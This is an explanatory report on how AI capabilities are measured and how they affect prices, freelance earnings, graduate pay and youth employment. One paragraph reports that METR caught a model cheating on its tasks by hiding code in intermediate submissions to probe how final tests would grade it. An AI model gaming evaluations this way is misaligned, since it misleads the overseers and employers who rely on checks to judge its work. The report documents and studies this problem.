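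METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people that long, not that it can work for that long. Its success varied by task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

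Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file, including the length at which a model succeeds four times out of five:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

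The right-hand column matters more to someone who wants to delegate without checking everything. Opus 4.6's time horizon was about seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's at a 50% success rate, but only 21 minutes longer at the higher reliability. The longest values are uncertain because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. On METR's fit, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

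Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how the final tests would grade it. Its time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Employers who rely on automatic checks have the same problem, because work can pass a check without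 being done, so they need more human checking.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and some abilities still grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are probably weaker at judgement because developers train them by automatic trial and error, which works best where a program can check the answer at once.

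METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate an 8-hour working day. Its tasks suit a newcomer with no background on the project, whereas an experienced employee knows the code, the customers and past disagreements. Most jobs also involve other people and aren't scored automatically. When METR had people judge AI's work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program, success rates dropped substantially.

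Outside software, how long a task takes a person may not be the right measure of whether AI can do it. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on freelance projects that take people longer. The agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a trained musician, but they took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. A rule such as "AI can now do a day's work" would therefore mislead a freelancer in either trade.

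### AI against experts and beside them

Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is a tougher measure than a judge's preference because the listener has to give up money.

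This result bears directly on the end of scarcity, because charities and campaigns pay for people who are unusually good at persuasion. But persuasion is partly a contest, and donors have a limited amount to give, so if every charity used the same system, each might gain much less than the one in the experiment did. Canvassers' pay would then depend on whether charities still wanted people to go door to door.

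*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every set of images. In the other, AI estimated the risk of cancer, one radiologist read most of the images with its help, and a second read only those with the highest risk.

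Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. In the interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), Lång and colleagues counted 44% fewer readings in the group with AI.

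So AI replaced many of the second readers and complemented the remaining ones by making them better at finding cancer. Because a radiologist looked at every image and no group used AI alone, the trial couldn't measure what the remaining radiologist contributed.

METR has had more trouble measuring how AI affects programmers. Between February and June 2025 it asked experienced open-source developers to choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Sceptics are right to point to this result, but it describes the tools of early 2025.

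METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten people who had also been in the earlier trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero. METR does not trust these estimates and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people who gain most from AI had started to avoid the experiment. Some refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

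METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken. METR is now considering shorter trials with better pay, using fixed tasks, and randomly assigning people instead of tasks. None of these changes would fully solve the problem that an experiment needs a group working without AI, which fewer and fewer programmers want to join.

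Experts and beginners may benefit very differently from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies based on the customer's messages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced agents' rate hardly changed. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did about as well as agents with over six months' experience who didn't have it.

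The system had learned from past conversations, so it passed the habits of the best agents on to everyone else. That narrows the gap in output between veterans and beginners, and the extra pay for scarce skill depends on that gap. This is a small example of the mechanism in Autor and Thompson's model, where pay falls when a machine takes over the part of a job that few people could do. However, the AI was an early one, and novices still answered customers themselves. Companies can now have a system reply to customers directly, which may help beginners much less.

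### People and AI together against AI alone

A worker may do better with AI than without it and still do no better than the AI alone. Testing this requires a group in which the AI works by itself, which many experiments don't include.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions.

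These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before most people had used a capable chatbot. A later experiment had a similar result for decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The doctors who could use the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, those with their usual reference sources scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 could have got better diagnoses from it but often didn't use them. However, the written cases already included the findings from questioning and examining the patient, and gathering those findings is a large part of a doctor's work in a clinic.

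Simple arithmetic shows why a good machine is hard to help. Suppose the AI is right with probability q, and a person reviews its answers, correcting a share r of the wrong ones and spoiling a share w of the right ones. The review improves accuracy only if

(1 − q)r > qw.

If an AI is right 60% of the time and a reviewer corrects half its errors, the reviewer can spoil up to a third of its right answers before the review lowers overall accuracy. The limit falls to about one in 18 when the AI is right 90% of the time, and to about one in 200 at 99%. A reviewer whose skill hasn't changed can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it as the AI improves.

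Even a reviewer who never introduces errors may not be worth paying. If 99% of reports are already correct, a reviewer who catches half of the bad ones saves one report in every 200. If a bad report costs $1,000, the review is worth $5 a report, less than the $15 it cost in the earlier example. If a bad report costs $100,000, the review is worth $500. Human checks could therefore disappear from routine work even while people can still improve it.

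Chess has already gone through the whole sequence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov describes a 2005 online tournament in which players could use any help. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were skilled at directing the programs and judging when to trust each one. Such teams, the centaurs mentioned earlier, kept their advantage for perhaps another decade.

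The chess players' skill was managing machines, which is what many people now expect to be paid for. In other work, that skill could lose its value much sooner or much later than it did in chess. AI is improving faster than chess programs did, but a chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, while a consultant's advice may take years to prove right or wrong. Judging by METR's failed AI-designed tests and the Remote Labor Index's easily fooled AI judge, people in late 2026 add most where nobody can score the answer quickly. Both results reflect AI at one point in time, and the best rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% little more than a year ago.

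### From hours saved to jobs and pay

In none of these studies could customers buy more when work became cheaper. The Swedish trial fixed the number of women in advance, so a 44% cut in readings per woman reduced the total number of readings by the same share. A hospital outside a trial could employ fewer radiologists, screen women more often, or move radiologists to patients who are already ill. If a radiologist spends a quarter of the week on screening, the saving is 11% of that person's time, which is more likely to shorten a waiting list than to eliminate a job.

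A GDPval score is further from a measure of employment than the number of readings in a real clinic, because no employer in the test chooses between the two reports, pays for the AI's mistakes or decides whether to replace somebody who leaves. A company may also keep a person because a client trusts her or a regulator requires a signature, neither of which a grader sees. And it may replace people with AI that scores badly if its managers overestimate the system or need to cut costs.

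Tests can include only work that someone has described in writing. Scale Labs excludes projects that need direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results. These exclusions probably make AI look more capable than it is, because AI handles slow feedback and unclear requests worst. But companies already use AI heavily in customer service, so leaving out that work might also hide some displacement of workers.

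These studies don't measure pay. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured how many problems support agents solved per hour. Novices improved by a third, which is compatible with the company raising their wages, hiring fewer of them or recruiting people it would once have turned down. Evidence on whether trained thinking is losing its premium has to come from what buyers pay and what graduates earn.

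## Prices, freelance earnings and the return to training

Companies that sell AI models charge by the token and publish their prices, so researchers can track the cost of machine thinking week by week. Human thinking in general has no such price list, but freelancers sell single pieces of it, and wage surveys show how much extra pay people get for years of training.

### The price of machine output

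Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, collected weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 for 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from almost every supplier. They matched most versions to test scores from Artificial Analysis and calculated several price trends, which differ widely.

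| Price | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Output of a fixed quality | −71% |
| Average paid per token | −17% |
| Versions already on sale, simple average | −14% |
| Versions already on sale, weighted by tokens sold | +11% |

Suppliers seldom change a version's price after launch. A given quality gets cheaper because new versions do more for the same money. A buyer content with last year's quality can now get it for $2.90 instead of $10. The average buyer pays $8.30 and gets a better model.

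Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found the same preference for upgrading. Their later journal article, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the intelligence score of the typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The article estimates that the price of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold in total. Models published for anyone to run cost about 90% less than private models with the same score. Many buyers still choose the more expensive private models, so they must be paying for something the score doesn't measure.

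Other estimates of the fall are much larger than 71% a year (a factor of about 3.4). Epoch AI calculated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. It measured the price of reaching a given score on a given test, whereas Zhang and colleagues weighted each model by usage and adjusted for speed and other features. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a newer Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

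None of these figures is the price of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens and attempts the task takes and on the cost of checking the result. If the token price falls by 71% but a newer model uses four times as many tokens to think a problem through, the run costs 16% more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out that much of the progress on advanced tests came only from using costlier models. They also cite estimates that the cost of getting a right answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

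Checking matters even more. The analyst's usable report cost $45 when the system succeeded four times in ten. Cutting the price of compute by 71% lowers that by only about $5, while a model that still costs $3 per attempt but succeeds eight times in ten lowers it to $22.50. Firms therefore have a good reason to spend their savings on better models.

### How much machine thinking there is

Li estimates in Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The raw computing power of the installed chips grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The two rates differ because newer chips can improve at running models by far more than their raw speed suggests, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*.

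In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated from projected memory-chip shipments that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could easily log more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. But an hour of agent time isn't an hour of finished work, and the number of people able to check the results isn't growing 4.6-fold a year.

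*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Lower prices explain only part of the growth in demand. Demirer and colleagues put the short-run demand elasticity just above 1, so a price cut barely changes total spending, yet OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold in a typical leading model's first year. Better models, new uses and new customers must account for most of that growth. In Garicano's model, people lose all their value only if there is more compute than worthwhile problems can use, and in 2026 there is too little compute.

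Leading AI models also lose their advantage quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical leading version loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies. The half-life is nine weeks in programming, but in translation the share doesn't decline at all, possibly because buyers of machine translation already have a model that is good enough. That would be bad for human translators.

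### Freelance writing, coding and translation

Data from freelance platforms should show a change in the price of thinking earlier than salaries do, because a client who orders one translation at a time can stop ordering without laying anyone off. The platforms also record the jobs and often the fees. The first studies looked at the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI models were far weaker than they are today.

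Hui, Reshef and Zhou used Upwork employment histories to compare freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT and image generators with those in less affected ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that, after these tools were released, freelancers in exposed writing services had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. These figures suggest that earnings per job fell by about 3%, either because clients paid less for the same work or because the jobs became smaller.

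In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job postings instead. Postings for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell 21% relative to postings for more manual work, and postings for image creation fell 17%. A 21% drop in postings is compatible with a 2% drop in jobs per freelancer if some freelancers left, since those who stayed would have lost less work each. Competition for the remaining postings increased.

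Translators and writers of standard text lost the most. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) cite an analysis of more than three million postings on a global platform in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*. Within months of ChatGPT's release, demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30%, and demand for the most standard writing, such as a company's "About Us" page, fell by half. Yilmaz and colleagues, whose work is also discussed in *AI and jobs*, found that translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average, while technical work benefited.

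These are relative changes, which makes them harder to interpret. Writers who lose work may bid for jobs in the comparison group and push down pay there, which would make the loss among writers look smaller than it was. Fewer postings could also mean that some clients now hire writers elsewhere.

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse. An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a client values an excellent page of text at $200 and an adequate one at $150, and ordinary writers charge $100 for an adequate page. An excellent writer can charge up to $150, because the client is then $50 better off with either writer. Once software produces an adequate page for almost nothing, the client is about $150 better off using it, so the excellent writer can charge no more than about $50.

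Both writers have lost $100. The client will still pay $50 extra for excellence but no longer pays for adequacy, which used to make up most of the excellent writer's fee. If the page takes two hours, $50 may not be enough for that writer to stay in the trade.

Excellent writers can also use AI to work faster, but this may not help for long. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most of them used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. The interviews suggest that once clients have the same tools, they base the price on the shorter time the work takes.

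Suppose a translator charges $60 for a job that takes two hours, and AI cuts the time to one. The translator earns $60 an hour until clients realise how long the job takes and offer $30. The translator is then back at $30 an hour and needs twice as many jobs to earn the same income. Whether those jobs exist depends again on how much more translation clients buy at the lower price, and some clients will have started using the software themselves. Interviews with 30 people can show how the price falls but not how common this is.

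Some freelancers gained. Teutloff and colleagues, as summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that demand fell most sharply for short-term jobs that AI could do instead. In fields where AI complements people, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Candelon and colleagues write that freelancers whose skills complement AI earn around 40% more than peers without such skills and that higher-value contracts have increased. The 40% figure comes from comparing different people, and those who learned to use AI early may already have been better paid.

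Freelance platforms mostly sell standardised, easily checked work, where machines undercut people first. Candelon and colleagues describe a wealth manager who charges less for choosing a portfolio, which software now does cheaply, and more for advice that keeps a client invested through a crash. If many sellers can do the same, the price of a product can fall without advisers becoming cheaper. Pay in ordinary jobs is a better guide than freelance earnings to whether human thinking in general has become cheaper.

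### What a degree earns

The US college wage premium, the extra hourly pay of graduates over people without a degree, has started to fall. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by the economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, in which the premium, measured in logarithms, fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026) converts this into a fall from about 87% to about 78%, roughly the level of the mid-1990s. Graduates' pay fell about 2% after inflation, its first such drop in data going back to 1979, while other workers' pay rose about 3.3%.

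About three-fifths of the narrowing in the graduate pay premium came from higher pay for people without degrees, not lower pay for graduates. The premium can shrink because builders and cleaners have become harder to hire, even if buyers pay as much as before for trained thinking.

Economists usually explain the premium as a race between technology, which raises demand for graduates, and education, which increases their number. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, writes that this race accounts for most of the long-run changes in American pay up to about 2015, and that unions and minimum wages also matter. Using the same kind of accounting, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín find that the premium fell after 2022 by more than the continued growth in the number of graduates can explain, and conclude that relative demand for graduates fell. Their series goes back to 1914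 and shows no earlier sustained fall. They measure demand as a residual, so it can also reflect anything else that raised the pay of people without degrees.

The economists then estimate how much of the fall in the graduate wage premium is associated with AI. On a 0-to-1 index of AI exposure, the average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 in 2022 and the average non-graduate's 0.302. By 2026, full exposure was associated with log wages 0.086 lower than no exposure. Multiplying 0.086 by the 0.171 difference in exposure between the two groups gives about 0.015, a little over a quarter of the total fall of 0.051. The economists say this link is not causal, and the Marginal Revolution post adds, without giving a reason, that its author does not see AI as driving the changes.

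The college premium peaked in the mid-2010s, before ChatGPT existed. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) offers an explanation that does not involve AI. New technologies require a lot of skill at first and less as they age. The creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. In the paper's model, this raises the college premium by 32% before the increase begins to reverse in the 2010s.

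The measured premium also depends on which workers are compared. The College Board says that full-time workers with four-year degrees earn about 60% more than those who finished only high school, and that this gap has been stable for decades. On either measure, graduates still earn far more than other workers. If the hourly premium kept shrinking at its 2022 to 2026 pace, it would take about 45 years to disappear. This figure illustrates how large the premium still is, but there is little reason to expect the pace to hold, since AI could do much less in 2023 than in 2026.

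### Pay in exposed occupations

Comparing occupations within the same industry removes some of the other explanations. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses official pay data from 2018 to 2025 to compare occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 10th, within American industries such as finance, information and professional services. Pay in the more exposed occupations was 6.7% lower in 2024, and 4.9% lower in 2025, than if it had kept up with pay in the less exposed ones since 2022. There was no detectable change in employment. The estimates allow for how suited each occupation is to remote work, which might otherwise have explained the gap.

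Pay for new jobs fell further. In a large dataset built from online CVs and job advertisements, the same comparison showed a fall of 8.7% in advertised pay and 10.8% in starting pay by 2026. The data company partly estimates starting pay, but not advertised pay. Pay for new jobs probably falls first, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff.

Junior positions had the largest loss, at about 7.5%, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions and no clear change for senior ones. Within junior positions, every age group had losses, including people over 40.

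Azar and colleagues also found fewer people leaving exposed jobs, including 29% fewer moving straight to another employer. Employers have to pay a scarcity premium when others are bidding for the same worker. If outside offers disappear, a firm can pay less even though the worker is as useful as before. This is close to what the end of scarcity would look like at an early stage, but it fits poorly with payroll research in which firms adjusted mainly through hiring rather than pay.

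The study measures how much AI could affect an occupation, not how much its employers use AI. It compares occupations with each other, so it can't show whether AI lowered pay overall. The gap did not widen between 2024 and 2025 in the official data.

### Schooling and experience

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) ask in *Practice Makes Perfect* which part of a trained person's knowledge has lost value. They separate codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as a surgeon's sense that the tension in a tissue is wrong. In their model, AI's codified knowledge is added to the worker's. If one worker has 15 units and another has 10, the first has 50% more. If AI gives each of them another 20, the first has 35 and the second 30, a difference of only 17%. The first worker's extra schooling therefore makes less difference,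 even though both workers have more knowledge to draw on.

They tested this on American earnings from 2018 to June 2026, comparing the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT's release, each year of schooling raised pay in the exposed occupations by 7.5 log points (roughly 7.5%). Afterwards, this return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the other group. By these estimates, someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague used to earn about 35% more and would now earn about 32% more. The result held when the researchers left out the technology sector, and they found no effect when they reran the test as if the change had happened at the start of the pandemic.

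The return to another year of work rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into a career, stayed about the same at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 log points at 25 years. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that practical judgement becomes more valuable when textbook knowledge is easy to get, and that long-serving workers lose some routines tied to older technology.

The early gain is consistent with the fall in junior pay, because another year of experience can become worth more either when people with some experience earn more or when beginners earn less. Azar and colleagues' figures point to beginners earning less. So far, wage data show the first years of experience gaining value, at least in the occupations most exposed to AI. The customer-support study might have suggested the opposite, since an AI assistant closed much of the gap in output between novices and veterans.

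New graduates seem to be worse off than the averages suggest. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial earnings were 13% lower and initial employment 5 percentage points lower for those most exposed to AI. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, so the 13% doesn't measure a pay cut for the same work.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a smaller difference for 2023 to 2025. Among people aged 22 to 24 who settled into new jobs, earnings grew about 1% in the most exposed industries and about 5% elsewhere. The gap was smaller for people aged 35 to 44, but this difference between the age groups could be due to chance.

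These results suggest that schooling pays somewhat less than it did in the jobs where AI can do the most, and that people entering those jobs are getting worse offers. Most of the premium for trained thinking remains, and some kinds of practical experience have become more valuable. Human thinking would stop being scarce in general only if the losses spread to experienced people and to occupations where AI can do little.

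### What students expect

Students have to guess what a skill will earn years from now. Enrolment in computing programmes in the United States has fallen, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures from October 2026. The fall is a sign of what students expect, but it doesn't measure what computing skills earn now.

Research summarised by the Federal Reserve (2025) shows that universities award more degrees in a field when demand for its graduates rises. But students can misjudge that demand, and they respond to headlines as well as salaries. *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, finds no sign that students are avoiding AI-exposed degrees in general. Computing may therefore be a special case, perhaps because AI's progress in writing code has had so much publicity.

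Falling enrolment can also raise later pay. Most students who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate around 2030. If demand for programmers has fallen by less than the number of new graduates by then, the graduates' skills will be scarcer and better paid than the students who stayed away expected.

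## Employment records since 2022

Payroll records show how employers have hired so far. ADP, an American payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people, shares anonymised records with researchers at Stanford University. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They first released the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They included only firms that appear in the records throughout, so that clients joining or leaving ADP wouldn't be mistaken for changes in hiring.

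ADP converts job titles into standard occupations. The researchers rank these by exposure to AI, mainly using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge the tasks in an official American catalogue of occupations. A task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. The researchers then divide occupations into five groups by exposure, with software developers in the most exposed group and cleaners and manual labourers in the least exposed.

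Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the two most exposed groups 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and among people aged 35 to 49, employment in these groups rose by about 10%.

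### What the 19% measures

Suppose two departments each employed 100 people aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. The department exposed to AI now employs 89, and the other employs 110. The exposed department has 11 fewer than in 2022 and 21 fewer than if it had grown like the other, a shortfall of 19% of 110.

The 19% gap could arise without either department dismissing anyone. Suppose that 100 young workers in each department quit, moved or turned 26 over the period, and that the exposed department hired 89 replacements while the other hired 110. The same gap would also appear if the exposed department had stayed at 100 young workers and the other had grown to 123, in which case no exposed job would have disappeared.

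The gap also counts some people twice. If ten graduates who would have joined the exposed department join the other one instead, the departments end up with 90 and 110 people. The gap is 18%, yet all 200 people have jobs. A similar shift explains part of the gap in the ADP records. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. By June 2026, that number had fallen by about six, and the number in other occupations had risen by about four. The total fell by about 2%, while every older age group grew.

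### Hiring, automation and pay

Employment of young people in exposed jobs can fall because firms hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that hiring explains the gap. Layoffs would have increased departures, but departures have fallen since 2022 in almost every kind of job, and among young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. However, the researchers also cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that exposed workers with degrees have been losing their jobs more often. Reduced hiring is also a form of displacement if AI is the cause.

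The researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index to test whether the way people use AI matters. The index sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. Occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over lost the most young workers. An occupation one standard deviation higher in this kind of use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Occupations in which people more often work with the model had no such loss among young workers and slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

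The link between handing tasks over to a chatbot and falling employment is the strongest sign in the study that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason for high interest rates to affect jobs differently depending on how people use a chatbot. The finding still relies on a language model's classification of conversations from one company's customers. The link remains in newer conversations, but the pattern for collaborative use among young workers is mixed.

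In the data Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, base salaries followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and starting salaries for young recruits showed no clear relation to exposure. Autor and Thompson's account of expertise suggests that pay should fall in entry-level jobs whose hardest task is automated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposite effects on pay may be cancelling each other out, or that employers are slow to change salaries. Their data also exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues found nearly the reverse in other data, with lower pay in exposed occupations and no detectable change in employment. Because the studies disagree about both pay and employment, neither is enough on its own to show that the premium for thinking is shrinking.

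### How much of the gap could be AI

The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations, when they use five other exposure measures, and when they include part-time workers. It is widest in the states with the highest Claude use per person. Interest rates are a weak explanation because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI.

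Education is the exception. The researchers compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms they could follow since 2018, and adjusted for other characteristics of the occupations. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (points) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
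| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and makes it hard to distinguish from zero. The better figure depends on why education matters. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If something else has harmed educated young workers, such as schooling they missed during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as ends of a range. The two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

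In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so education can't fully explain the decline. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young people fell in general, and exposure made little difference. The link between AI exposure and falling youth employment is therefore clearest in work such as clerical jobs and weakest in the graduate professions, where people usually expect AI to devalue trained thinking.

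Some of the divergence also began before generative AI. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when many of them could move online, and their lead over the least exposed occupations peaked in mid-2020 at 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. That lead has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points were a reversal of the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 were a decline below the 2018–2019 level.

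Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the later fall in employment also has earlier causes. Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT could plausibly have had an effect, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment would drop after a delay, as firms stopped replacing people who left.

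A single lasting cut in hiring can keep reducing the number of young workers for years. Suppose 25 people join a firm at 22 each year and stay until they turn 26, so it always has 100 of them. If it permanently cuts its intake to 20, it has 95 after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four. A cut in the spring of 2022 would shrink this age group steadily until the spring of 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the steady widening of the gap as evidence that AI is the cause. The widening rules out a simple return to normal after the pandemic, but not a lasting cut in hiring unrelated to AI. Records from 2027 will be more informative, because a gap caused only by a cut in 2022 should have stopped growing by then.

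*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) provides a separate check using US government records that link employers with their workers, grouped by industry and state instead of occupation. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries, mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring of young people dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released, compared with hiring of older people in the same industries. Monetary policy explains up to a quarter of the relative decline.

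The drop coincides with ChatGPT's release, but its abruptness raises some doubt that AI caused it. Firms can take many months to reorganise work around AI, and the first version of ChatGPT was far less capable than today's systems. A fall within the first quarter or two would have to come from employers who expected to need fewer juniors, or from something else at the time. Tucker also finds that some shifts began at the start of the pandemic, and suggests remote work and rising educational levels as possible reasons.

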